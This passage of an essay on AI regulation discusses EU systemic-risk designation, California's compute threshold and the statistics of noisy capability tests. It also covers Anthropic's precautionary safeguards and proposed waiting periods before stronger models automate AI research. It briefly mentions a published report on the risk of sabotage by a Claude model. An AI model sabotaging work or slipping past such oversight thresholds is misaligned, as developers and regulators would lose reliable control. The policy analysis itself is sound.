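The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite passing the limit. But it has to support this with evidence, and if the Commission isn't convinced, the extra duties stay. For a model below the limit, the burden is on the Commission, which can still designate the model as posing systemic risk after considering criteria such as benchmark results, the number of users and the quality of the training data.

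The EU can reasonably include more models because its duties are milder. Developers have to test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but they don't automatically have to stop training. Wrongly including a model slightly below the leaders creates some extra work for its developer, while a mistaken duty to delay could make the developer lose the race.

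A definition based on the most advanced models has another weakness. A model that matched the leaders in 2025 may be far behind them a year later without having become any safer. The computing threshold partly solves this, because the amount of computing that went into a model doesn't fall when a better one appears.

### Thresholds that ignore rank

A fixed threshold applies to two tied companies in the same way, regardless of which is ahead. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can count these operations from its own records, so the count is much less noisy than a comparison with a rival's secret model. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it.

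A threshold for a dangerous capability is closer to what people care about than a model's rank, but the tests are noisy. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a large class of dangerous tasks. A model that solves 90 of 200 in a test scores 45%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 52%. A regulator who acts on the score would not require the safeguards, but one who acts on the upper end of the interval would.

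If the model's true score were exactly 50%, applying safeguards based on the estimate would miss it half the time. Using the upper end of the interval would miss it only about 2.5% of the time, but would often apply safeguards to models whose true scores are below the threshold. For example, a model with a true score of 43% would get them in about half of all tests.

Extra safeguards are worth adding when the probability that a model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm they would prevent, is greater than their cost. If the test is the only evidence, a model whose 95% interval just reaches the threshold from below has about a 2.5% chance of being above it. Adding safeguards at that point makes sense if the harm is at least 40 times their cost. Waiting until the estimate itself reaches the threshold, when the chance is about 50%, makes sense only if the harm is no more than twice the cost.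 For catastrophic risks, it is usually better to act when the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold.

Using the upper end also rewards careful testing. If the developer ran 800 tasks and the model still solved 45%, the interval would narrow to 42% to 48%, and the model would no longer need the safeguards. Under a rule that required proof of danger, a developer could avoid the safeguards by running a small test.

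Anthropic has acted on uncertainty in this way. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Under the same approach, the doubling threshold would have counted as met in July, because an error of just 2% in METR's figure of 1.97 could put the true value above 2.

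Fixed thresholds don't remove Anthropic's worry about careless competitors, because a company that adopts them voluntarily can still lose ground to one that doesn't. Anthropic proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards. Limits on how companies use AI for research could also apply to every developer, whoever is ahead. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and favours a longer period and caps on the computing power that companies can use for AI research.
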